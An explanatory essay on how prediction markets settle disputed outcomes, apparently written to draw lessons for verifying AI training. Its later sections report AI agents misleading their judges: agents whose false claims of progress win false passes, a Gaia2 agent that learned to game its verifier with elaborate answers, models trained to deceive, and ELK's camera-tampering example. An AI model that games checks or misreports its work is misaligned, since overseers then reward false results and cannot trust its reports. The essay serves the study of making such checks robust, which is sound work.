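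DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that Kalshi's internal markets team decides how each market settles. Traders can ask the team to settle a market, but it doesn't have to agree. If the outcome is ambiguous or disputed, the Outcome Review Committee of Kalshi's board can make a binding ruling. Kalshi can also settle a market at its last traded price if it considers the outcome unresolvable. Traders have no formal arbitration, independent appeal or ombudsman. Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook (Kalshi, 2025) provides for an Appeals Committee and has a rule on voting by board members with an interest in the matter, but both are internal to the company.

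### The contract on Iran's supreme leader

In early 2026, Kalshi offered a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by a given date. Khamenei died in a military strike on 28 February. Many traders expected "yes" to pay $1, since a dead leader no longer holds office. But the contract had an exception for death, under which Kalshi would settle at the last price traded before he died. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Kalshi said it included the exception to comply with American laws against profiting from death and assassination. Traders were especially angry because the company had promoted the market heavily.

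Suppose a trader held 1,000 "yes" contracts and the last price before Khamenei's death was 40 cents. The trader would receive $400 instead of $1,000.

The exception also depended on timing, because trading continued while rumours of the death spread. Kalshi first announced that it would use the last price before "confirmed reporting of death". As InGame points out, this would in effect have paid people for the death, because the price had already jumped on unconfirmed reports. Kalshi then called its announcement "grammatically ambiguous" and used the last price before the death itself. If the price had reached 80 cents by the time of confirmation, this change would have cost the trader in the example $400.

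Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, insisted that the company had not changed the rules. Breen confirms in *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* that the exception also appeared in Kalshi's earlier filing with its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Traders who read the rules could therefore have known about it. But Kalshi's two announcements gave different prices for the same contract, so even a careful reader could not be sure how the company would apply the exception.

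Mansour promised to refund all fees and cover every trader's net loss. The Wall Street Journal put the cost at $2.2 million, according to Prediction Desk's *kalshi faces iran market backlash*. Some traders posted records of what they said were remaining losses, and an employee replied that the repayments appeared as separate credits. The trader in the example would get only the fees on top of the $400, because $400 is already more than the $300 the contracts cost. Finance Magnates' *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi* reports that a law firm was investigating the settlement for a possible class action.

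Other platforms settled similar contracts differently. PredictIt paid "yes" on whether Khamenei would leave office by 1 May, and Gemini paid "no" on whether he would remain in office through the end of March. Gemini's exchange has the same regulator as Kalshi, which suggests that such a market could run in the United States without a special price for death. On Polymarket, death counted as leaving office, but traders disputed whether there was a consensus of credible reporting by the 28 February deadline.

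Kalshi then wrote the exception into its general rulebook, effective 17 March. According to Prediction Desk's *Kalshi puts death in the fine print*, the company can now use an even earlier price if the events leading to a death affected trading. The Outcome Review Committee can set a price if no traded price seems fair. The new rule makes clear that the time of the death matters, not the time of its confirmation. But somebody at Kalshi still has to decide when traders could first have seen the death coming, and large payments may depend on the answer.

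### Accountability and self-interest

An exchange pays winning traders with the losing traders' money, so it usually has no direct stake in which side wins. Kalshi did have a stake in the Khamenei market, because paying $1 for a death could have caused trouble with its regulator. Everybody could see that conflict of interest, whereas an anonymous UMA voter's bets may stay hidden.

Kalshi also covered part of its traders' losses, while Polymarket refused refunds after the mineral-deal vote. A company with a name, an office and a licence has reasons to compensate customers that a crowd of token holders lacks. But the contract did not require Kalshi to reimburse anyone, and the $2.2 million it paid was small compared with the amount traded, which reports put at between $21.7 million and nearly $55 million. Traders can't count on being reimbursed after a mistake that costs hundreds of millions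 of dollars.

A regulated exchange can also limit what a manipulator might gain. For one group of political contracts, Kalshi sets an "accountability level" of $25,000 per trader for each possible result. When a trader exceeds such a level, an exchange can generally ask them to explain their position or stop adding to it.

The regulator gives traders some protection against the exchange, which can try to change contracts they already hold. In October 2025, Kalshi's *CFTC Emergency Rule Filing Regarding the Determination of Election Contracts* (2025) amended contracts the company had already certified. In July 2026, Kalshi filed another emergency rule to force the liquidation of certain trades involving Michigan residents. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended that rule and directed Kalshi to fulfil the trades. The UMA voters who ruled on the mineral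 deal had no such authority above them. But the order concerned Kalshi's power to cancel trades, not a ruling on what had happened. A trader who thinks Kalshi has misjudged an event still has to persuade the company or go to the regulator or a court.

### A judge fixed in advance

In January 2026, the investment firm a16z crypto published *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, in which the political economist Andrew Hall proposes replacing such discretion with a language model. Whoever creates a contract would choose the exact version of the model, the prompt and the information sources it may use. The creator would record these choices on a blockchain so that nobody could quietly change them, and traders could inspect them before betting. After the event, the model would run with that prompt, and its answer would determine who gets paid.

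This would prevent some of the failures described earlier. The model owns no tokens and has no bet. If nobody can edit the prompt after trading starts, the platform can't add a requirement after the event, as Polymarket did in the market on Strategy's bitcoin. Hall also argues that the design is very hard to manipulate, because an attacker would have to corrupt the model's sources or poison its training data long in advance. He considers both more costly and less certain to work than bribing a judge or editing a map.

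A model that is hard to tamper with can still give the wrong result if the evidence it reads is wrong. Someone can edit a map without touching the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. If the contract names the war map as its source, a perfectly accurate model will read the false advance and pay the wrong traders. Innocent errors have the same effect. Hall describes a contract on when the American government shutdown would end, which was settled by the website of the Office of Personnel Management. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the website did not change until the 13th, so people who had correctly bet on the 12th lost. A model applying that rule would have made the same decision.

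Hall acknowledges that attackers could plant stories and recommends using several different sources. That helps more with a presidential election, which thousands of journalists cover, than with the explosion near Beit Shemesh, where bettors concentrated on one reporter because so little other evidence existed.

#### Practising on the judge

A fixed model, unlike a human judge, also lets an attacker practice without limit. Suppose each draft of a forged press release has a 2% chance of convincing the model. If the drafts succeed or fail independently, a forger who privately tests 100 of them has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87% chance of finding at least one that works. Kota puts the cost of a ruling by UMA's experimental model judge at about half a cent, so 100 tests would cost about 50 cents. Nobody would see the failed drafts, whereas someone who sent 100 forged documents to Kalshi's staff would soon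 attract attention.

Practice does not guarantee success, because the forger doesn't know which genuine reports will appear on the day or whether the model's search will find the forged page. But the forger can test each draft alongside different sets of likely reports and choose a draft that usually works. The forger can also choose which contract to attack, and will prefer one with few other sources.

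Hall argues that traders who know the model's habits can adjust their prices to account for its mistakes. In his words, "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." This is reasonable if nobody is causing the mistakes deliberately. If a model tends to call any dark jacket a suit, traders will pay more for "yes". But a forger can also exploit a predictable mistake. In the arithmetic experiment described earlier, a policy learned to trigger a checker's error with a single word, and its accuracy collapsed.

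A platform could make it harder to practice against the judge by keeping the prompt secret until trading ends. But traders would then be unable to inspect the judge before betting, and being able to do so is one of the proposal's main attractions. If a contract runs for a year, people also have a year to find the fixed model's weaknesses, and nobody can replace the model with a better one without breaking the commitment.

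Hall recommends starting with contracts that have little money at stake. This would expose the model's ordinary mistakes while they cost little, but it would reveal less about manipulation, since few people would bother to forge a document for a small prize.

### Tests on past questions

Kota tested how well models judge when nobody is trying to fool them, using 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already resolved. For each question, a search engine gathered up to ten pages published no later than a day after the resolution date. DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model read the same pages, answered yes or no and stated their confidence. Kota calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables.

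| Method | Share matching Kalshi's result |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 59.0% |
| One model alone | 81.2% to 82.4% |
| Majority vote of three models | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Vote after the models read each other's arguments | 76.1% |

Voting helped very little because the models often made the same mistakes. If three independent judges were each right 82% of the time, their majority would be right about 91% of the time. But when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. All three models agreed on more than half of the questions the majority got wrong.

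The counts in Kota's paper do not support its explanation for the poor result after debate, which is that a confident but mistaken model talks the others out of a correct answer. After reading each other's arguments, the models changed only 88 individual answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. A net loss of two answers can't explain a drop of about seven percentage points. The counts imply that each model was right only about 75% to 76% of the time in the debate version even before the debate began, so something else in that version must have lowered accuracy. The experiment does not show that debate itself does much harm.

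The models' weighted vote was 92.9% accurate on sports questions but only 58.0% accurate on questions about companies. Many errors came from the search. On one question, the S&P 500 share index had passed the required level, but the search returned only old forecasts. All three models answered "no", as if the lack of a report showed that the event had not happened. They could not answer that the evidence was insufficient, and Kota recommends adding that option. UMA's model judge already has a "too early" answer for such cases. Kota also suggests taking market prices directly from a price database.

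In another case, the pages contained the answer. The question was whether a budget law would cut Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, by at least $800 billion. The models found estimates that implied a cut of about $825 billion, but they all answered "no" because no page explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law.

#### Sending the hard questions to people

Agreement and confidence still help identify easy questions. On 563 of the 1,189 questions (47%), the models agreed and their average confidence was above the median. They were right on all but 12 of these, or 97.9%. When the models split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. Kota therefore proposes that models settle the confident, unanimous cases and people settle the rest.

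This would save a lot of work, but the 97.9% may be somewhat inflated because Kota set the confidence threshold using the same questions. Kota also did not test planted pages, and points out that all three models would read the same one. If a forgery fooled only two of them, the disagreement would send the question to a person, but if it fooled all three, their confident agreement would skip human review. A forger who can practise on the models can aim to fool all three.

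These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones would probably make fewer honest mistakes. *Empirical evidence in AI oracle development*, an earlier Chainlink test that Kota summarises, reported 89.3% accuracy on 1,660 Polymarket results. It included only markets with more than $100,000 of trading, which tend to have good press coverage, and did not exclude events that may have been in the model's training data.

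### Agreement with a vote

UMA's voters see only disputed questions, so a model's accuracy on easy ones is weak evidence of whether it could replace them. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed at least once before resolving. They told the models to search only for information available before the decision and asked each model about every market three times. The model's majority answer matched the final result in 89.6% of markets for DeepSeek V3.1, the best model, and 71.4% for the worst, a search version of GPT-4o.

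Wen and colleagues treat the final result as the correct answer, but voters can be wrong. A model that recognised that Ukraine had not agreed to the mineral deal would be marked wrong. If voters get 10% of disputed questions wrong, a model that is always right will agree with them 90% of the time, while a model that copies all their mistakes will agree 100% of the time. A platform that chose between the two by this test would pick the worse judge. Kota's test has the same weakness, because it treats Kalshi's own rulings as the correct answers.

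Some of the 259 results may not come from votes. Wen and colleagues included any market with a dispute and a final resolution, and they describe the typical sequence as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. On Polymarket, a first dispute only resets the market, so the second proposal in that sequence would have stood without a vote. The study also relied on the models to obey the instruction about dates, and a model that came across a later report of the result could have repeated it.

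The models were consistent. Alibaba's Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of markets. This consistency could help traders know what to expect, but a model can also repeat a wrong answer every time.

Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from a market's rules whether anyone would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. A platform therefore can't rely on these models to pick out the contracts likely to be disputed and reserve them for human judges.

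### When the agent writes the evidence

AI developers often use language models to judge work that has no simple test, such as booking a hotel on a website. The judge receives screenshots, a list of the agent's actions and the agent's written reasoning, so the agent writes part of the evidence about its own work. Some agents in the earlier studies made up results, but an agent may also be wrongly passed just for describing its failure as a success.

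*Gaming the Judge* (2026) compared two agents built on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, on 50 web tasks. The researchers told one agent to report its problems faithfully and the other to sound confident and play its problems down. The agents succeeded at almost the same rate, but two model judges overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points.

The instructions might also have changed what the agents did, so the researchers ran a stricter test. They had another model rewrite only the reasoning in 800 records of agents at work, leaving every action and screenshot unchanged. In one record, an agent that should have booked a room from 30 March clicked on 31 March. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, correctly marked this as a failure. After the reasoning was rewritten to say that the agent had selected the 30th, the judge marked it as a success, although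 the wrong click was still in the record.

Across nine judges, false claims of progress caused more false passes than a confident tone did. For GPT-4o and another judge, false claims raised the rate of false passes by 20 to 30 percentage points, compared with 5 to 10 points for confident wording alone. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the increase was only about 7.5 points. All nine judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may check claims against screenshots more carefully.

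The researchers then tried several remedies. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase in false passes from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini. Taking the majority of many rulings by the same judge also helped somewhat. Removing the reasoning altogether left the agent nothing to exaggerate, but the judges then missed more real successes. The share that o4-mini recognised fell by about 13 points, which in training would leave more honest work unrewarded.

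*Gaming the Judge* shows that the judges were easy to mislead, but the misleading text was produced on a researcher's instructions. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), an agent learned during training to mislead its judge. Gaia2 is a set of tasks on a simulated phone, such as finding out which city most of the user's friends live in. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference solution. Ordinary code checks exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model checks whether free text has the right meaning.

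This division of labour makes the verifier far more reliable than a model that judges the whole task. On 450 runs labelled by people, the combined verifier matched the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it passed were real successes. When the same language model was given all the actions and criteria and asked for a verdict, it matched the labels 72% of the time, and 53% of the runs it passed were real successes.

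The remaining model check could still be exploited. On search tasks, the agent's only scored action is the message containing its answer, so most of the reward depends on the model's verdict on that message. During reinforcement learning, the agent began to send messages full of elaborate text that gave no useful answer but led the model to pass them. Froger and colleagues fixed this by adding a separate check on the message's style, which applies to every task and does not depend on the correct answer. In their follow-up experiments, the agent no longer got false passes this way.

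## Can more sources, larger stakes or appeals make manipulation unprofitable?

The thermometer in Paris was easy to exploit because the bets depended on it alone. Suppose a market instead uses the median, or middle, reading of five sensors. An attacker who heats one or two sensors cannot push the median above the highest reading from the untouched sensors. The attacker has to heat three to choose the result.

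Suppose each attempt to heat a sensor costs $100 and guards have a 30% chance of noticing it. The prize is $20,000 and the penalty for being caught is $50,000. Heating one sensor costs $15,100 on average, less than the prize, so it is worthwhile. If the chances of detection are independent, guards notice at least one of three attempts with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. Heating three sensors therefore costs about $33,000 on average, so the extra sensors make the attack unprofitable.

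This assumes that the attacker has to corrupt each sensor separately. If three of the five send their readings through one supplier's software, someone with access to it can change all three at once, and the chance of detection falls back to 30%. News reports have the same weakness. If five newspapers report a missile strike but four of them copied the fifth's story, bettors need to pressure only the reporter who wrote it. A designer should therefore count the separate people or systems an attacker has to corrupt, which may be far fewer than the number of sources.

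Shared errors also weaken panels of language models, as in Kota's test of three models. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a panel of n judges is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced less than one. By this formula, no number of extra judges with the same correlation could raise the panel's worth above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

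Using different kinds of judges helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping and found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. But the whole panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not eliminate shared errors. These figures measure unintentional errors, so a panel may protect even less against deliberate forgery.

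### The influence of one source

*Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives a limit on what an attacker can achieve by corrupting one source. It proposes that a language model read many sources and publish a probability, which would set the reference price for a tradable contract. Suppose this probability is a weighted average of the probabilities the sources suggest:

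P = Σ wⱼpⱼ, where the weights wⱼ add up to 1.

Corrupting source i can change pᵢ by at most 1, so it can change P by at most wᵢ. With n equally weighted sources, that limit is 1/n, so an attacker who corrupts one of ten sources can move the price by at most 10 cents on the dollar.

The result holds only if the sources are independent, the attacker corrupts only one, and the weights stay the same. If four other sources copy the corrupted one, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The post acknowledges that a language model may combine sources differently. For example, a forged document might cause the model to ignore the genuine ones.

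The limit also protects a yes-or-no contract much less than one that pays in proportion to P. Suppose the honest sources give P = 0.45 and the judge rules "yes" above 0.5. Raising P by 0.1 then changes the payment from nothing to the full dollar. One reader of the post objected that the number of websites reporting a claim does not show whether it is true. Another pointed out that if the design depends on a list of trusted sources, the market could use those sources directly.

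A developer training an AI can do the same by requiring several checks, such as hidden tests, a formal proof and a person's inspection. The checks need to fail for different reasons, because the AI can find a gap they all share and training can then reinforce exploiting it.

### A protocol that matches the stake to the prize

Reliable sources do not help if voters profit from ignoring them. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu and colleagues propose a protocol in which only challenged answers go to a vote, as with UMA. Voters commit stake that they can lose for voting wrongly, and they must stake at least as much as they could gain from a false result.

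Let π be the most that anyone could gain from a false result. The protocol estimates it from the open interest, which is the total value of the outstanding bets. Let α be the share of the votes that decides the result. The voters must together commit at least

r = π/α.

If π is $650,000 and α is UMA's threshold of 65%, r is $1 million. An attacker who controls 65% of the votes then has at least $650,000 at risk, which is as much as they could gain from the false result.

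Voters may commit the same stake to several markets, so a second condition keeps them from overcommitting it. The protocol divides the stake each market requires among that market's voters in proportion to their commitments, and no voter's shares may add up to more than the stake they own. A voter with $1 million could be the only backer of either of two markets that need $600,000 each, but not of both. A market that fails either condition has to wait for a later round.

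Voters also need a reason to check the evidence. Each market has a fixed pool of rewards, which voters share in proportion to their stake. Suppose two voters commit $600,000 and $400,000, and checking costs each $1. The smaller voter receives 40% of the pool, so the pool must be at least $2.50 to cover that voter's cost. To find the smallest sufficient pool, the protocol goes through the voters in order of their checking cost per dollar of stake. It includes each voter whose share would cover the cost, and tries different pools until the committed stake reaches r. For several markets at once, it relies on a group of large voters and pays them enough to break even if every other voter joins.

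The market pays traders as soon as the vote decides the outcome, but the voters' stake stays locked during a review period. While it is locked, anyone can post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the voters were wrong, those who supported the false result lose their stake and their reward. Traders keep their payouts, and the forfeited stake compensates the people who lost money. Since the voters who forfeited it had at least π at risk, it should cover the losses if the estimate of π was right.

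Liu and colleagues prove that, in any market that meets both conditions, no group of voters can profit from a false result. They also show how to set rewards so that the voters the protocol relies on do best by taking part. The security proof assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated result, that the reviewer is always right and that nobody can gain more than π. The reward analysis assumes that every voter has checked the evidence, so it does not cover a voter who saves $1 by copying the others.

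The estimate of π may also go out of date. In the market that depended on Emanuel Fabian's report, bettors wagered most of the money during the dispute. A stake based on open interest at the time of the challenge would have been far too small, unless the platform stopped trading or kept raising the required stake.

#### What the rewards would cost

The researchers estimated the cost by simulating the protocol on 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets, using the stakes that UMA voters actually held. They excluded 24 of these markets because even the voters' entire stake would have been too small. They did not know what checking costs, so they drew it at random around three averages.

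| Average cost of checking | What it represents | Reward that covers 99% of single markets | Reward that covers 99% of batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | A search assisted by AI | About $20 | About $200 |
| $1 | 5 minutes of work at $12 an hour | About $120 | About $1,000 |
| $4 | 20 minutes of work at $12 an hour | About $480 | About $4,000 |

The batches are groups of disputes that UMA's voters decided in the same round. They cost more partly because the method for several markets is more cautious. The rewards for single markets are low because one or a few large voters can often supply all the stake a market needs, so the protocol is cheap but very few people may examine the evidence.

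The simulation leaves out the interest voters lose by locking up their stake. At 5% a year, $1 million earns about $270 in 48 hours, the reference review period. This is more than double the $120 in the table, although voters can spread the loss over several markets.

### Who reviews the reviewer?

The stake deters voters only if they lose it when they vote falsely. Suppose somebody appeals 80% of false results and the reviewer recognises 90% of those as false. The guilty voters then lose their stake in only 72% of cases, so the required stake rises from $1 million to about $1.39 million. If an attacker can bribe the reviewer to uphold a false result, no stake is large enough to deter the voters.

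A reviewer who makes honest mistakes can drive away honest voters. The larger voter in the earlier example receives $1.50, spends $1 on checking and has $600,000 at risk. If the reviewer wrongly punishes one honest vote in 10,000, the voter loses an average of $60 per vote to gain 50 cents. Real rewards would have to be much higher than in the simulation, unless the reviewer almost never made such mistakes. Ambiguous questions, such as whether Zelensky wore a suit, would be especially risky for voters. Liu and colleagues exclude them from their guarantees, because a reviewer cannot fairly punish a wrong answer when no answer is clearly right.

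Adding a second reviewer above the first doesn't remove the problem, because the second reviewer could also be corrupt. The protocol limits the damage, since a corrupt reviewer cannot reverse payments to traders, but the reviewer could still protect guilty voters or take the stake of honest ones.

In AI training, a quick verifier could score every attempt and a more careful reviewer could examine the disputed ones. But finding someone to dispute a score is difficult. Traders who lose money because of a false result have a reason to appeal, but nobody loses money when an agent earns reward with a forged test result. A developer could train a second agent to find false passes, but it might learn to invent them, as the auditor in Rosu and Wang's experiment did.

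#### An agent has nothing to stake

A stake has no clear counterpart in AI training. A voter gives up money they already own and could have spent elsewhere. An AI agent in training usually owns nothing that it carries from one task to the next. The developer can subtract reward for a forgery, but this differs from taking a stake in several ways.

The developer can set any penalty without asking the agent to deposit a stake first, so the main constraint becomes detecting manipulation rather than raising enough stake. Subtracting reward compensates nobody, whereas forfeited stake can repay traders.

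A bond also discourages people from making claims they doubt, because they choose whether to risk the money. A developer could imitate this by letting an agent choose how much reward to risk on each claim. If the possible gain and loss are equal, the agent gains on average from any claim with more than a 50% chance of passing the check. If the loss is nine times the gain, the chance must be above 90%. But the agent is still betting on whether the check will accept its claim, so it has as much reason to bet heavily on a reliable forgery as on good work.

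### Delay, audits and recovery

Delaying payouts gives people time to notice tampering, such as the false advance on the Ukraine war map. But traders cannot use their money while they wait. At 5% interest a year, a one-week delay on $10 million of bets costs them about $9,600. Liu and colleagues avoid this cost by locking only the voters' stake, but a longer review period then leaves less stake free to back other markets.

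If a developer waits a week to confirm a result before rewarding it, and training continues in the meantime, the reward applies to something an older version of the agent did. The agent may no longer behave that way, so the reward is less useful for training it. If training stops during the wait, the developer loses a week of training time.

Later audits can be more thorough than routine checks because they cover only a sample. If a developer audits 5% of attempts and an audit exposes a forgery 80% of the time, the developer exposes 4% of forgeries. If a forgery takes no effort to make, a successful one earns 1 and an exposed one earns nothing, the penalty for exposure has to exceed 0.96/0.04 = 24 to make forging unprofitable.

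The usual training method can cancel the effect of such a large penalty, because it divides rewards by their group's standard deviation. If seven attempts earn 1 and an audit gives the eighth −24, the seven each get a weight of about +0.38 and the eighth gets about −2.65. The weights would be the same if the eighth got −5. The developer can leave out the division, but rare, large penalties may then make training unstable. Auditing more attempts avoids both problems but costs more.

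Recovering a payment is difficult once the winner has deleted the account, as the trader in the Paris case did. A platform could hold large winnings until an audit ends, but honest winners would have to wait too.

A developer cannot simply take a reward back from a model, because training has already changed the model's weights. The developer can restore a version saved before the false reward and train it again. If an audit exposes the forgery 400 training steps later, restoring that version also discards whatever the model learned honestly in those steps. The developer can instead penalise the same trick in later training, which keeps the honest progress but works only if the model still uses the trick where the audit can catch it.

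A platform can also limit how much a manipulator could win. If all the voters together own $8 million of stake and the threshold is 65%, the protocol can secure at most $5.2 million of open interest, so the platform could stop accepting new bets at that point. A limit on the whole market is harder to evade than a limit per trader, because one person can open several accounts. But people can still bet elsewhere, and the limit gives traders less reason to do research. Liu and colleagues suggest sending markets that are too large for the voters' stake directly to the reviewer, but the largest sums would then depend entirely on the only judge whose rulings the protocol does not check.

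In training, a developer could offer smaller rewards on tasks with weak checks. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attempts would cancel this reduction too, since a group that earns 0 or 0.2 gets the same weights as one that earns 0 or 1. Using fewer such tasks would reduce the incentive to forge evidence, but it would also give the agent less practice at them.

### Paying people to agree when no record exists

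Audits and appeals require somebody who can find out what happened. For some questions nobody can, at least not before the reward is due. For example, economists may never know for certain how much a new law changed employment, because they cannot observe the same country without the law.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose paying each forecaster according to a later forecaster's opinion. People arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives a payment that depends on whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one. If the previous forecast was q₀, a forecaster says q and the final forecast is f, the payment is

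f × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − f) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose a forecaster raises the forecast from 50% to 70%. The forecaster earns about 0.17 if the final forecast is 80% and loses about 0.17 if it is 40%.

Paying a forecaster based on the next forecaster's report would not work, because the next forecaster can be misled. In an example by Srinivasan and colleagues, the first forecaster privately learns something that makes the probability either 49% or 99%, while the second knows almost nothing. The payment depends only on how well the first forecast fits the second. If the probability is 49% and the first forecaster reports it honestly, the second stays near 49% and the first scores −0.693. Falsely reporting 99% raises the score to −0.055, because the second believes it.

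The lie becomes less useful when many other people make forecasts before the market closes, because their information outweighs it. The parameter δ measures how informative each later forecaster's private evidence is, from 0 for useless to 1 for conclusive. The limit on how much a liar can expect to distort the final forecast shrinks in proportion to (1 − δ)^k after k more people have made forecasts. If δ is at least 0.1 and every possible piece of evidence has at least a 10% chance of appearing, the limit is 0.27 after 20 forecasters and 0.03 after 40.

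Srinivasan and colleagues prove that with enough later forecasters, each forecaster does best by telling the truth if everyone else does. The proof assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs, reason perfectly and have evidence that is independent given the true answer. Copied news reports violate the last assumption. If 40 later forecasters have all read the same forged document, they will reinforce the lie instead of correcting it.

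An ordinary market would probably not work if it paid traders according to its own final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, compares such a market to a bubble. It also describes a market that researchers did settle this way, on whether scientific findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly. But the traders had expected the real results to determine their pay, so this does not show how they would behave if they expected the price to determine it.

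#### When everyone tells the same lie

The proof covers one person who lies while the others are honest. If the forecasters coordinate, they could all report the opposite of what they believe, turning 70% into 30%, and earn exactly what they would have earned for honesty. They could also all report the same number whatever they know, but the market scoring rule makes that unattractive because everyone after the first forecaster would earn zero.

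The problem is worse if the market scores each forecast against another one a fixed, even number of steps later. Forecasters can then alternate between 0% and 100%, so that each forecast completely reverses the previous one, exactly matches the one it is scored against and earns an infinite score. Scoring every forecast against the same final one prevents this.

Srinivasan and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that forecasters would coordinate on reversing their answers. Strangers would find that hard, but copies of one AI model may give matching answers without communicating, because they have the same weights.

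*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a related method, peer prediction, to language models. One model answers a question, and a separate "expert" model uses this answer to predict what another model will say. The first model's score is how much its answer raises the logarithm of the probability that the expert gives to the other model's actual answer. If the first answer raises that probability from 20% to 40%, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69.

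To test peer prediction scores as a training reward, the researchers first taught a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. Training on these scores then restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. This worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. But only one of the four models that supplied the answers had instructions to deceive.

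Qiu and colleagues varied how many of four models were deceptive. A 7-billion-parameter expert gave honesty higher scores when one model deceived, but gave deception higher scores when two or more did. A much smaller expert still gave honesty higher scores with two deceivers, and its results were mixed with three. The reason is unclear, and the proofs do not cover collusion.

A simpler training method produces coordination by itself. The developer samples several answers to a question from one model and rewards those that match the most common answer. If the model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%, the wrong answer usually wins the vote and becomes still more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives a model towards whichever answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong. The reward can help at first if the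 model's most common answers are mostly right, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that performance can later collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes. In an experiment in *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model's answers came to agree much faster under this method than when the correct answers determined the reward, but its accuracy did not improve to match.

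*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of such training on science questions, a small model gave the final answer "0" to unrelated problems. In one, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but then answered "0". All its sampled answers agreed, so it received the full reward.

Peer prediction should discourage models from always answering "0", because an answer that never changes gives the expert no new information. But an expert that hasn't learned that the models always answer "0" might treat the first "0" as informative, use it to predict the next one, and so reward both.

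Srinivasan and colleagues mention a more dependable safeguard, which is to put trusted forecasters at the end of the market. In training, a developer could similarly mix in questions that have independently checked answers but look like all the others. A model that always answered "0" would then lose reward on those questions, and the developer would need to check only a sample.

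## Can training tell a true result from a tampered measurement?

Mixing in checked questions keeps a model honest only about matters that somebody can check. On harder questions, the model may know that a measurement is false when nobody training it has noticed. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how developers could train a model to report what it knows in such cases in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Researchers now call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

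### The diamond in the vault

In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to operate. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A second model, trained on people's ratings of such videos, scores each forecast, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast scores highest.

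Some sequences stop the thief, while others let the thief take the diamond but leave the camera showing a picture of it, such as the photograph taped over the lens in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022). The video looks the same in either case, so both kinds of sequence get the same score.

The predictor must have represented the tampering in some form to predict that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft. ARC therefore considers adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly when people are unsure.

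This training could produce a reporter that says what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond (a direct translator), or one that works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that (a human simulator).

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| The thief takes it in view of the camera | "No" | "No" | Yes |
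| The thief tampers with the camera clumsily | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| The thief tampers so well that nobody could notice | "No" | "Yes" | No |

The two reporters earn the same reward wherever people can check, so the reward does not favor the honest one. Labelling mistakes favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 5 of 1,000 training videos, it matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 995.

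Developers could install more cameras that watch one another. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it, because a capable enough system may find a plan that fools every sensor. They would also prefer not to build a system that keeps searching for such plans.

ARC examined many ways to favour the direct translator and found a possible failure in each. For example, a skilled operator could stage thefts that fool ordinary viewers and label them correctly. A reporter that simulates ordinary viewers would then lose reward, but one that simulates the operator would not. That reporter would still miss tricks the operator could not have invented.

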